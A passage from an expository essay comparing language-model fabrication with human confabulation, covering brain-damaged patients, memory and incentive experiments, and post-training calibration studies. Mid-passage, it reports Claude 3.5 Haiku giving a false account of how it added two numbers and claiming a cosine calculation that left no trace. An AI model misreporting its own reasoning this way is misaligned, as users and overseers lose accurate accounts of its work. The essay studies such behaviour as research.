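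An invented birthday would normally pass a check of this kind, because the model did produce it. The check might still help if the model's probabilities were spread across the whole year. The date the model gave would then have been unlikely beforehand, and comparing it with the model's earlier predictions could reveal the mismatch. But Lindsey's planted words were far more out of place than any date after "was born on", so we don't know whether the mechanism is sensitive enough to catch a guess.

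## Confabulation in patients, and how far the word fits language models

When healthy people mistake the source of a memory, the error is usually small, such as crediting a joke to the wrong friend. After some kinds of brain damage, a person may take a memory from decades ago for the present, or describe events that never happened. This is called *confabulation*, which means saying something false without intending to deceive and without knowing that it is false. Whether the word fits what a chatbot makes up depends on what goes wrong in these patients.

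### A patient who thought it was 1976

Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a 61-year-old man, C, whom a neighbour found collapsed on the pavement. C drank a bottle of whisky a day and had Korsakoff's syndrome, in which a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1) severely impairs memory but affects other mental abilities much less.

C told his doctors that it was December 1976, when it was August in the early 2000s. After about ten weeks in a hospital in central London, he said that he had been there for two days and that he was on the coast of Essex. He said that he had not seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, but his brother visited every week. He also said that he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, but he had done that job 30 years earlier.

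His IQ was 90, not far below the 101 his doctors estimated he had before his illness. On questions about his own life, he scored 21 out of 21 for his childhood and zero for recent years. A brain scan showed marked shrinkage of the frontal lobes, and Kopelman attributes the persistent confabulation to this.

Kopelman also gave C questions designed to elicit confabulation, including some that almost anyone should answer with "I don't know". The table compares C's confabulated answers with the average for two healthy people of similar age.

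| Subject of the question | C | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the person's life | 11 | 0 |
| Present time and place | 9 | 0 |
| Facts about the person's life | 7 | 0 |
| General knowledge | 2 | 5 |
| Personal events that hardly anyone would remember | 5 | 2 |
| General facts that hardly anyone knows | 1 | 2 |

C confabulated freely about his own life, but he confabulated about general knowledge no more than the healthy pair did. A question about a stranger's birthday belongs in the last row of the table, where C invented only one answer. The numbers are small, and an earlier patient of Kopelman's, AB, gave more false answers about general knowledge than the healthy pair (7.8). Still, C did not stand out on the kinds of questions where language models fabricate most readily.

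### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

In 1901, the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer divided confabulations into two kinds. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the modern terms, *provoked* and *spontaneous* confabulation, to a 1987 paper by Kopelman. Provoked confabulations are responses to a question or a memory test, while spontaneous ones come without prompting. Kopelman found that when patients with Korsakoff's syndrome or Alzheimer's disease recalled a short story, their errors resembled those of healthy people who had heard it long before. He suggested that provoked confabulation is a normal response to a weak memory, and that spontaneous confabulation requires frontal damage as well as memory loss.

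Armin Schnider, a neurologist in Geneva, found further evidence that spontaneous and provoked confabulation are separate. Among patients with equally poor recall, some confabulated spontaneously but added few false words when recalling a list, and others did the opposite (Schnider, 2003). The patients who added the most false words also tended to recall more correct ones and do better on a test of verbal fluency. Schnider suggests that provoked confabulations are a side effect of retrieving more. A low answering threshold would likewise produce more right answers along with more wrong ones.

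Spontaneous confabulators often act on what they say. One of Schnider's patients, a dentist, repeatedly left the hospital because he believed patients were waiting at his clinic. Evidence rarely changes such beliefs. A patient in Berne conceded that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

### Failed searching and checking

An early theory held that patients confabulate to fill embarrassing gaps in their memory. Schnider tested this with questions about things that don't exist, such as "Where is Premola?" and "What is a waterknube?" Confabulating patients were no more likely to answer than other patients with amnesia, so they have no general urge to fill gaps. *Confabulations (II)*, a review of the theories, calls the gap-filling view outdated, although patients' wishes may still influence what they confabulate about.

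The psychologist Morris Moscovitch proposed instead that confabulation results from a fault in how patients search their memory and check the results. Some memories come to mind automatically in response to a cue, but others require a *strategic* search, in which a person works out what to look for, follows up leads and rejects results that can't be right. Moscovitch argued that this work depends on the frontal lobes, and that if it fails, a patient accepts whatever the cue brings up.

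Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice (1996) looked for the same steps in healthy people by asking them to think aloud while answering questions about their own past. People often began with a wrong memory and then corrected it, for example because it conflicted with something else they knew. In Burgess and Shallice's model, one process specifies what to look for and another edits what comes back. Confabulation can follow if the specification is too loose or the editing fails.

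This theory predicts errors about any subject that requires a strategic search, not just the patient's own life. Moscovitch and Brenda Melo (1997) gave patients cue words and asked for a related event, either personal or historical. Confabulating patients invented events of both kinds. Asaf Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues (2006) described confabulating patients who struggled to distinguish pictures they had seen from very similar new ones. Such patients seem to have lost both a quick sense of whether a memory is the right one and the slower checks that might catch a wrong one.

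### Memories that do not belong to the present

Schnider's theory starts from the observation that most spontaneous confabulations contain real memories. For example, C had been an aircraft technician, and the dentist had treated patients. Schnider proposes that a filter that normally marks such memories as irrelevant to the present has failed.

To test the filter, Schnider showed people a long series of pictures, some of which came up more than once, and asked them to point out the repeats. An hour later, they saw the same pictures in a different order and had to point out only repeats within the second run. Every picture was familiar by then, so people had to sense whether they had last seen it a few minutes or an hour earlier.

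In the second run, every spontaneous confabulator had a larger increase in false "repeats" than any healthy person or any other patient with amnesia. Schnider then followed eight patients for five years. Those who stopped confabulating also recovered on the task, and those who continued kept failing it.

*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) places the filter in the rear part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Recordings of brain activity in healthy people suggest that it acts 200 to 300 milliseconds after a memory is triggered, before the person recognises what the memory is. This could explain the patients' certainty, because a memory that the filter fails to block already feels like the present by the time they are conscious of it.

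The theory explains only some confabulation. Schnider acknowledges that most patients who confabulate in conversation have a working filter. The task also predicts confabulation less well in groups of patients selected for a single cause of brain damage, including the group that Gilboa and colleagues studied. Failed checking seems to be the better explanation for many false replies to questions, while a failed filter seems to better explain why some patients try to go to work in a clinic they left years ago.

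Schnider also doubts the proposal by Marcia Johnson and her colleagues that confabulation is a failure of source monitoring. Some patients with poor memory for sources don't confabulate, and tests of source memory have not reliably identified the patients who do.

### When monitoring fails and when only memory does

Poor memory might by itself make people bad judges of what they know, since they have less information to base their judgments on. In 1986, Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire tested this with Hart's procedure in patients with amnesia. One experiment used general-knowledge questions, and another used questions about sentences the patients had recently studied.

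The patients with Korsakoff's syndrome were poor at predicting what they would recognize. The other patients, including those with memory loss from electroconvulsive therapy, were about as accurate as people without amnesia. Severe memory loss can therefore leave the feeling of knowing intact.

Korsakoff's syndrome often involves frontal damage, which is a likely reason for the difference. Schacter (1987) reviews evidence that frontal damage can markedly change how patients with amnesia perform on memory tests. Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire (1989) found that patients with frontal damage but no amnesia had largely normal memory, but their feeling of knowing for recently learned sentences was less accurate.

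These experiments show that knowledge and monitoring can fail separately, so the number of facts a language model has learned is weak evidence of how well it can judge what it knows. The experiments concern answers that patients could not recall. They don't show how confident patients were in false answers, or that poor monitoring caused anyone to confabulate.

### Invented reasons

People also give false explanations of their own behaviour. Some of the clearest examples come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snow scene. He then chose matching pictures from a set, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with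 his left.

The shovel matched the snow, but the left half of his brain, which controlled speech, had not seen the snow. When asked about his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga proposed that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter" that explains a person's actions using whatever information it has.

Healthy people can do something similar. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, an experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the switch at the time in only about 13% of these trials. Otherwise they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that only the wrong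 photograph had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as detailed and certain as those for real choices, which suggests that people may partly construct their explanations of real choices too.

### How Claude explained its arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false explanation of this kind when researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had traced the features that produced its answer, 95. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92 by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60. Another group computed the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

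When asked how it got the answer, the model described using the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found that the model had used the same two groups of features, so it had not switched to the school method.

The explanation was partly right, because the model did use a stored result for 6 + 9, but the researchers found nothing that corresponded to carrying a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding is whatever training produced. Its explanations therefore need not be based on that method.

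The split-brain patient is a closer parallel to the model than C is. Both the patient and the model gave an explanation that would usually be right for someone in their position but did not come from the process that had produced the behaviour. However, the patient had lost a physical connection, while the model's later tokens can still attend to the hidden states from the sum. The model's explanation is also only one example, from a method that the researchers estimate gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

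### Testing the comparison

The table compares C with two fabrications by language models: the false citation Claude 3.5 Haiku gave for Andrej Karpathy and the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai.

| Feature | C | The citation | The birthdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Yes | Yes, though the paper exists | Yes |
| Plausible | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| No intent to deceive | Yes | No sign of intent | No sign of intent |
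| No awareness of error | Apparently | Unclear | Unclear |
| Damaged checker | Probably | No | No |
| About the speaker's own life | Mostly | No | No |

*Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that a confabulating patient could say something true by luck, and *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* also rejects falsity as part of the definition. A model could also be right by luck. If one of DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Kalai's birthday had been correct, the model would have produced it in the same way as the other two. A count of false answers therefore slightly underestimates how often a model makes things up.

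The inventions in all three cases are plausible, but this is weak evidence of a shared cause because healthy people's inventions are plausible too. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a dataset of false answers from people asked about things they did not know. One person, asked about an American retirement account, invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payments from age 65. Both details were wrong, but a financial adviser might use all the same terms.

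Intent is hard to establish from words alone. Clinicians accept that patients like the dentist are sincere partly because the patients act on their beliefs, even to their own disadvantage. A chatbot that answers a single question gives no such evidence. Neither example suggests that the model represented the answer as false and gave it to mislead, but the answers alone can't rule that out.

The comparison is least secure on **awareness**. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 3 accepted most of its own wrong answers, although its hidden states contained signs of the errors. If awareness means only having information that could have prevented the error, many model fabrications don't meet the definition of confabulation. Patients may have some of this information too. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports a trial in which treated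 patients confabulated less and became less certain, so some of their ability to check memories may have survived the injury.

**A damaged checker** is the feature of confabulation that fits models worst. Patients lose a check that once worked, whereas a base model fabricates from the start and gains a check in post-training, such as Claude's default of declining questions about unfamiliar names. In the citation example, that check was intact, but Karpathy's familiar name suppressed it. The model's error was more like that of a healthy person who mistakenly feels sure they know where Yale is.

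**Autobiographical content** is typical of patients' confabulations but absent from most fabrications by models, except when a model explains its own workings, as in the arithmetic example.

The citation does resemble C's errors in one respect. C attached a real job to the wrong year, and Claude attached a real paper to the wrong author. But many references that models invent are to papers that don't exist, and a birthday picked from the whole calendar isn't a misplaced fact either. Those cases are more like provoked confabulation in a person who never learned the answer.

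A wrong date can also have a different cause. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes confabulation, in which the knowledge is missing, from *semantic illusion*, in which the knowledge is present but goes unused. In the standard human example, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. A model makes this second kind of error if it gives the wrong year for a treaty when answering a series of questions about it, but the right year when asked directly. Such a model needs help using the knowledge it has, and teaching it to abstain would only hide that knowledge.

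### What each name implies about the cause

"Hallucination" suggests faulty perception, but *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) objects that language models don't perceive anything and that their errors come from training data and probabilities. A person who hallucinates a voice has a false experience and may report it accurately, whereas DeepSeek-V3 had no false evidence of a birthday to report.

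Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed the blunter word "bullshit" in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They take it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that bullshitters differ from liars in misrepresenting what they are up to rather than what they believe, and that what they say may be true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes his definition alongside their claim. Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's developers designed it to produce text that looks truthful, and that the program can't care whether the text is true. They also object to "confabulation" because it implies that something has gone wrong, although the same process produces the model's true statements.

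That last point is sound, and the theorem of Kalai and colleagues supports it, since it derives errors from ordinary, successful training. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. A more testable objection is that if models were indifferent to truth, their replies should not depend on their internal signs of being right. Researchers changed the replies of both Gemma 3 and Claude by altering such signals, so the replies do depend on them to some extent. The signals are imperfect and models often fail to use them, but "indifferent" is too strong as a general description.

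The word fits some individual cases better than others. When researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it claimed to have done the calculation, but they found no trace of one. Anthropic's article calls this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, and uses "confabulate" for cases where a familiar name leads Claude to answer a question it doesn't know the answer to. The two words mark a real difference, although the researchers' tools reveal only part of the model's activity and may have missed a calculation.

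*Confabulation* (2024) argues that its title word is better than "hallucination" because it doesn't imply that models have sensory experiences, is less stigmatising for people with mental illness, and signals a lack of malice. The word still suggests a humanlike mind, and researchers disagree on what it means for a model. Farquhar and colleagues use it for arbitrary wrong answers, whereas *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses it for output that stays incorrect whatever one changes while the model is running. A model that alternates between the right protein and a neighbouring one confabulates only by the first definition, while one that repeats the same invented birthday every time confabulates only by the second.

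## What pressure and motive do to people's answers

People who don't know an answer are often rewarded for giving one anyway, with a mark in an exam, an interviewer's approval or a more comforting picture of their own lives. The terms "confabulation" and "bullshit" don't explain why they answer instead of keeping quiet. *Motivated completion* means filling a gap in one's knowledge because an answer, or a particular answer, is rewarding. The phrase can describe three different effects.

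A witness who did not notice the colour of a getaway car may say "blue" under pressure from the police, while privately thinking that blue is only a little likelier than other colours. Pressure has lowered her threshold for answering, but she still judges correctly how little she knows. She may also choose blue over green because the police already suspect someone with a blue car, which biases what she invents. If she later feels certain that she saw a blue car, her judgment of what she knows has changed, and telling her to answer only when she is sure will no longer help.

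### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and silence earns nothing. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p \times 1 - (1-p)\times k$$

Answering is better than silence when this is above zero. Rearranging gives *p*(1 + *k*) > *k*, so a person should answer when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If errors carry no penalty (*k* = 0), the threshold is zero and every guess is worth making, even a guess at a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The threshold is 1/2 when *k* = 1 and 3/4 when *k* = 3. An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns an average of 0.6 points with no penalty, 0.2 with a 1-point penalty and −0.6 with a 3-point penalty. Someone who wants points should give that answer in the first two cases and withhold it in the last, although their knowledge is the same in all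 three. Awarding *s* points for "I don't know" raises the threshold to (*k* + *s*)/(1 + *k*).

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, built a model of remembering around such a threshold. As in Nelson and Narens's account, a person gives their best candidate answer only if they are confident enough in it. The model predicts two scores. *Quantity* is the share of all questions that the person answers correctly, and *accuracy* is the share of their answers that are correct. A witness who names three of the five people at a meeting, and nobody else, has a quantity of 60% and an accuracy of 100%. A wrong fourth name lowers accuracy to 75% but leaves quantity unchanged.

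Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person whose best candidates are right half the time. The person's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100% and is perfectly calibrated. If confidence can take any value in that range and *t* is the threshold, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1+t}{2}, \qquad \text{quantity} = \frac{1-t^2}{2}$$

| Cost of an error | Threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy | Quantity | Points per question |
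|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 25% | 87.5% | 21.9% | 0.125 |

This person would score zero by answering everything if the penalty for an error were 1 point, and would lose a point per question if it were 3. Withholding answers helps, but it loses more quantity for each point of accuracy gained as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1/2 adds 25 points of accuracy and loses 12.5 points of quantity, while raising it from 1/2 to 3/4 adds only 12.5 points of accuracy and loses nearly 16 points of quantity.

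These figures depend on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, accuracy would stay at 50% whatever the threshold, and withholding answers would only reduce the number of right ones given. If the person were 100% confident in every right answer and 0% confident in every wrong one, any threshold above zero would produce perfect accuracy without withholding any right answers.

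### What incentives change

Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model on 71 students at the University of Haifa, who took a 60-question general-knowledge test twice. About half had to recall the answers, and the rest chose from five options. The first time, they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate each answer's chance of being right. The second time, they could skip questions and earned one shekel for each right answer. A wrong answer cost some students one shekel and the rest ten.

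| | Forced to answer | Free to skip, errors cost 1 | Free to skip, errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, accuracy | 46.7% | 76.4% | 88.1% |
| Recall, quantity | 46.7% | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| Five options, accuracy | 63.5% | 84.4% | 91.1% |
| Five options, quantity | 63.5% | 47.3% | 43.6% |

Letting students skip questions raised accuracy considerably, and the larger penalty raised it further. In the recall test, the larger penalty does not seem to have reduced the number of right answers, but the students who faced it happened to know more to begin with. After adjusting for this across both tests, Koriat and Goldsmith estimated that the larger penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%.

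The students improved their accuracy by screening their answers, not by finding better ones. Only 1.1% of answers differed between the two tests, and those changes were as likely to make an answer worse as better. Earlier studies had found that paying people to recall as much as possible did not generally help them recall more. Pressure can lead people to give answers they would otherwise have withheld, but it doesn't add to what they know.

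Koriat and Goldsmith estimated each student's threshold by finding the confidence level that best separated the answers the student gave from those the student withheld. A single cut-off per student correctly sorted 92% of the decisions. The average threshold was 0.61 when errors cost one shekel and 0.84 when they cost ten. The rule gives 0.50 and 0.91, so the larger penalty raised the threshold, but by less than it should have. This may be partly because students who ended up with a loss didn't have to pay it, which made the larger penalty less severe than it looked.

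In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants lost all their winnings if they gave a single wrong answer. A quarter of them gave no wrong answers. Compared with a mild penalty, this rule raised accuracy by 15 points and lowered quantity by 13. Letting people skip questions under the mild penalty had raised accuracy by 19 points and lowered quantity by only 3, so the further gain in accuracy came with a larger loss of quantity, as predicted by the simulation.

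*No Special K!* (2007) studied the same kind of decision on questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, with a penalty of either a quarter of a point or 4 points, which correspond to thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8. A blind guess on a question with five options has a 0.2 chance of being right, so under the smaller penalty it neither gains nor loses points on average. The paper analyses the results with type 2 signal detection, the approach behind the type 2 ROC curve.

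Outside the laboratory, people can choose how precisely to answer as well as whether to answer. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the model to include this precision, which they call "grain size". Someone who isn't sure of a friend's birthday can say "some time in autumn", which is less useful than a date but much more likely to be true.

### When confidence is a poor guide

In Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment, the students rated their confidence before hearing about the money, so it shows that incentives move the threshold but can't show whether they also change confidence. A second experiment, with 30 students, provides a little evidence on this. Half of the students took the paid test first and rated their confidence afterwards, and the order made little difference to how well their ratings matched their answers. However, the groups were small and errors cost only one shekel.

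The main purpose of the second experiment was to vary how good people's monitoring was. It mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as who composed the "Unfinished Symphony". Schubert did, but many people confidently name Mozart or Beethoven. The students had to recall the answers, and in the paid test they gained as much for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one.

The deceptive questions were also harder, which alone could explain lower accuracy. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore made a third set by combining some of the ordinary questions with very difficult ones that rarely bring any answer to mind. Students forced to answer did about as badly on this set as on the deceptive questions.

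| Questions | Right when forced to answer | Accuracy when free to skip | Quantity when free to skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.9% | 75.0% | 22.3% |
| Deceptive | 11.8% | 21.0% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary and very difficult | 11.2% | 63.0% | 8.6% |

Skipping questions raised accuracy more than fivefold on the mixed set, but by only 9 points on the deceptive questions. The students lost money on the deceptive questions they chose to answer because they fell short of the 50% accuracy they needed to break even.

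The students were about as cautious on the deceptive questions as on the ordinary ones. Their estimated thresholds were 0.63 and 0.68, and in both cases they mostly gave the answers they felt sure of. But their confidence was much less closely related to whether they were right on the deceptive questions, with a gamma of 0.26 compared with 0.90 on the ordinary ones. They thought that about 32% of their answers to deceptive questions were right, when only 12% were.

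Frequent wrong answers can therefore have two causes, which call for different remedies. A penalty for errors will quickly make people more accurate if they guess because guessing is rewarded, but it will mainly make them answer fewer questions if their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Cacioli's comparison of four language models suggested the same pattern, in which models with more informative confidence gained more from abstaining.

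### Inventions that become memories

Koriat and Goldsmith's students never learned which of their guesses were right, but witnesses often get feedback because interviewers react to their answers. In *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), the psychologist Maria Zaragoza and colleagues tested what happens when an interviewer presses a witness to make up an answer and then approves it.

People watched a film clip and then answered questions about it. Some questions were about things that never happened, such as where a character was bleeding after a fall, though the film showed no injury. They had to answer every question, even if they could only guess. The interviewer told them that some of their invented answers were correct and acknowledged the others without indicating whether they were right.

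When Zaragoza and colleagues tested them a week later, witnesses claimed to remember seeing some of the things they had made up. They did so more often, and with more confidence, when the interviewer had confirmed the invention. One to two months after the interview, they were also more likely to include the confirmed inventions when describing the film in their own words. Each witness had some inventions confirmed and others not, so the difference can't be due to one group being more suggestible.

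Later experiments found a similar effect when people had to invent the cause of something they had seen. A remark such as "that's right!" made them more likely to include the invented cause in their own account a week later, even when the experimenters warned them before that account that the interview had been misleading.

This experiment is the closest human parallel to rewarding a language model for guessing. The witnesses had to answer, so the confidence threshold for answering was zero, as it is under any grading scheme that gives "I don't know" no more credit than an error. They had no relevant knowledge, so they invented their answers, and they then received approval whether or not those answers were true. In Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments, incentives changed which answers people were willing to give. Here, pressure and approval together also changed what people later believed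 they had seen.

Johnson's account of source monitoring suggests how this could happen. A witness may have to picture a wound to say where a character was bleeding, and this leaves a memory with some of the visual detail of a real event. Approval gives the witness a reason to trust that memory. If the witness later forgets the effort of making it up, they have little left to help them distinguish it from what they saw in the film.

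The parallel between witnesses and models is limited. Someone who tells a witness "that's correct" presumably knows what was in the film, so it is partly reasonable for the witness to become more confident. The clearer mistake is to remember having *seen* the invented detail. A reward in training changes the model's parameters directly, making similar answers more likely, rather than giving the model a statement to weigh.

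The damage in these experiments was also confined to particular memories. Nobody showed that the witnesses became worse at judging what they knew about other films or anything else. Training rewards a model over a very large number of answers and could in principle teach it a general habit of confidence. These experiments can't show whether that happens, because they approved only a few invented answers in one interview.

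### Confabulations that lean towards the pleasant

Patients who confabulate are usually not offered points for their answers. If motive affects those answers, it is probably through what the patients would like to be true. They believe what they say, so the motive need not involve a decision to mislead.

Conway and Tacchi's *Motivated confabulation* (1996) describes one such case. OP, a patient with frontal lobe damage, held firmly to a set of plausible but false memories in which some relatives had been close and supportive. In reality, the family relationships had been disappointing. In the same year, Villiers and colleagues described a patient who repeatedly told doctors that he had taken a day trip to Tokyo just before entering hospital. His relatives said that he had never been to Tokyo but had always wanted to work there.

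Single cases like these are easy to select because they make good stories, so the psychologist Fotopoulou, with Conway and other colleagues, compared groups in *Is the content of confabulation positive?* (2008). They collected false memories from 10 confabulating patients with amnesia, 10 healthy people and 4 patients with amnesia who did not confabulate. Raters who knew nothing about the study judged how pleasant each false memory was. The confabulating patients' false memories improved on their real experiences significantly more than the other groups' did, and more depressed patients had more pleasant confabulations. Because only four patients had amnesia without confabulation, the study provides little evidence about the effect of memory loss alone.

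Patients' real lives differ, and researchers can't always establish what happened in them. For a second experiment, *Self-serving confabulation in prose recall*, Fotopoulou, Conway and colleagues (2008) therefore gave patients and healthy people short stories to remember, so that everyone started from the same known facts. The stories were pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, and people took in some as being about themselves and others as about someone else. Confabulating patients recalled about as little as other patients with amnesia. But the confabulating patients changed unpleasant stories about themselves in ways that made them look better, which they did not do for stories about other people. This time the bias had no significant relation to mood, so the link with depression in the earlier group of 10 patients may not be reliable.

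The tendency holds only on average. Fotopoulou's doctoral thesis, *Confabulation* (2005), examined 13 patients with severe confabulation and includes a case study of a patient whose confabulations were paranoid. One woman in the thesis, whom Fotopoulou calls Dora, dreamt that rats had come into her house. The following week she insisted that there had really been rats in her room the day before, and she clearly remembered her fear.

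A fault in controlling memory could also produce pleasant falsehoods without any wish behind them. On Schnider's account, a failed filter lets patients mistake old memories for present reality. Many of them once had work, a home and living parents, and are now in a hospital ward, so any fault that replaces the present with the past will tend to make life seem better than it is. Much of what patients confabulate also comes from their old habits. Habit alone could explain why one of Schnider's patients, a dentist, kept leaving for his clinic.

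Another experiment partly addresses this objection, because it compared pleasant and unpleasant memories from the same past. In a 2007 paper also called *Confabulation*, Fotopoulou, Conway and Solms report that confabulating patients mistook past events and thoughts for current ones more often than other patients with amnesia did. The difference was larger for pleasant events. But people may think and talk more about pleasant events, which would make those memories easier to retrieve whether or not the patients wanted them to be current.

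The experiment with stories is harder to explain this way because the stories were new to everyone. Even so, a patient who has forgotten an unflattering detail may fill the gap with what they normally expect of themselves. Most people expect to behave reasonably well, so the result would look self-serving even if the patient had no need for comfort.

Fotopoulou and colleagues combine the two explanations, proposing that weak control over retrieval causes the confabulation and also gives wishes more influence over which memories come to mind than they have in a healthy person. The bias toward pleasant content would then be an exaggeration of the way people ordinarily remember themselves. This proposal fits the results, but so does an account based only on habits and expectations. An experiment to distinguish them would have to make a falsehood more desirable without making it more familiar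 or easier to imagine.

A bias toward pleasant answers also doesn't show that patients have a lower answering threshold, because it concerns what they say, not how readily they answer. *Do confabulators really try to remember when they confabulate?*, a case report by Zannino, Barban and colleagues (2008), comes closer. Their patient had what they call a "compulsion to provide verbal responses", and the problem extended to tasks that did not involve memory. But the patient also failed to choose the kind of thinking each task required, so a readiness to answer was at most part of the problem.

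## Whether training for helpfulness weakens self-knowledge

In Koriat and Goldsmith's study, incentives changed how readily students answered, but not what they knew. In Zaragoza's study, an interviewer's approval led witnesses to remember things they had made up. Post-training also rewards answers, and it could affect a language model in either of these ways. It could instead teach the model to use the information it has about its own knowledge.

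### Four hypotheses

Post-training might have any of these effects:

- It lowers the answering threshold. The model has as much information as before about what it knows, but answers at lower confidence.
- It damages the internal signal, so that the model's activity no longer separates what it knows from what it doesn't as well as it did.
- It disconnects the signal from speech. The activity is still informative, but the model's statements reflect it less.
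- It improves monitoring, because the signal becomes sharper or the model's statements reflect it better.

The table uses invented figures to show what each one predicts after post-training for a base model that gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. Before post-training, the model replies "I know" for 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, like Model B in the earlier example. The last column is the *d′* a researcher would get by reading the internal signal with a probe.

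| Effect of post-training | "I know" when right | "I know" when wrong | *d′* of the replies | *d′* of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Lower threshold | 93% | 67% | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Damaged signal | 80% | 70% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Disconnected signal | 80% | 70% | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| Better monitoring | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 1.68 |

Lowering the threshold raises both percentages but leaves *d′* unchanged, apart from rounding. A user would struggle to tell this from a damaged signal, because the model wrongly claims to know 335 answers in one case and 350 in the other. The difference appears when a developer tries to repair the model by raising the threshold until the model again claims to know 70% of the answers it gets right. False claims then return to 30% in the model whose threshold had dropped, but fall only to 58% in the model with the damaged signal.

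A model's replies alone can't show whether post-training damaged its internal signal of what it knows or disconnected that signal from what it says. Telling these apart requires comparing the model's internal activity before and after post-training. Several of these effects can also occur together, since post-training combines several kinds of examples and rewards.

### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

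An early sign of trouble appeared in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted the probabilities the model gave to options A to D in multiple-choice questions against how often those options were right. The model was well calibrated after pre-training and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning, the stage that adjusts a model to earn higher rewards.

Kalai and colleagues, who reprint the plots, explain why a base model should be calibrated in the first place. Pre-training reduces the model's loss, which is the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over real texts *x*, where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to a text. Let *A* be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some cut-off probability. Multiply all their probabilities by a number *s*, then rescale everything so that the total is still 1. At *s* = 1, the loss changes at the rate

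$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{ds} = \hat p(A) - p(A)$$

where *p̂*(*A*) is the total probability the model gives to these texts and *p*(*A*) is their true share of the training distribution. If the model gives them too much, the rate is positive, and a slightly smaller *s* would reduce the loss. Pre-training therefore tends to remove overconfidence of this kind. Training for reward has no such correction built in.

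The argument is about the probabilities of texts, and the GPT-4 plots show the probabilities of four answer letters. Neither involves the model's own statements about what it knows. The finding is also hard to follow up in later models. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

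### Six pairs of models

An assistant differs from its base model in its post-training and in its chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Earlier studies tested assistants only in the chat format, so their results couldn't show whether the training or the format caused the loss of calibration. To separate the two, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models in three conditions: the base model, the post-trained model given the same plain prompt, and the post-trained model in its chat format. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the answer letter.

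| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained in chat format | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained, plain prompt | Calibration error, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
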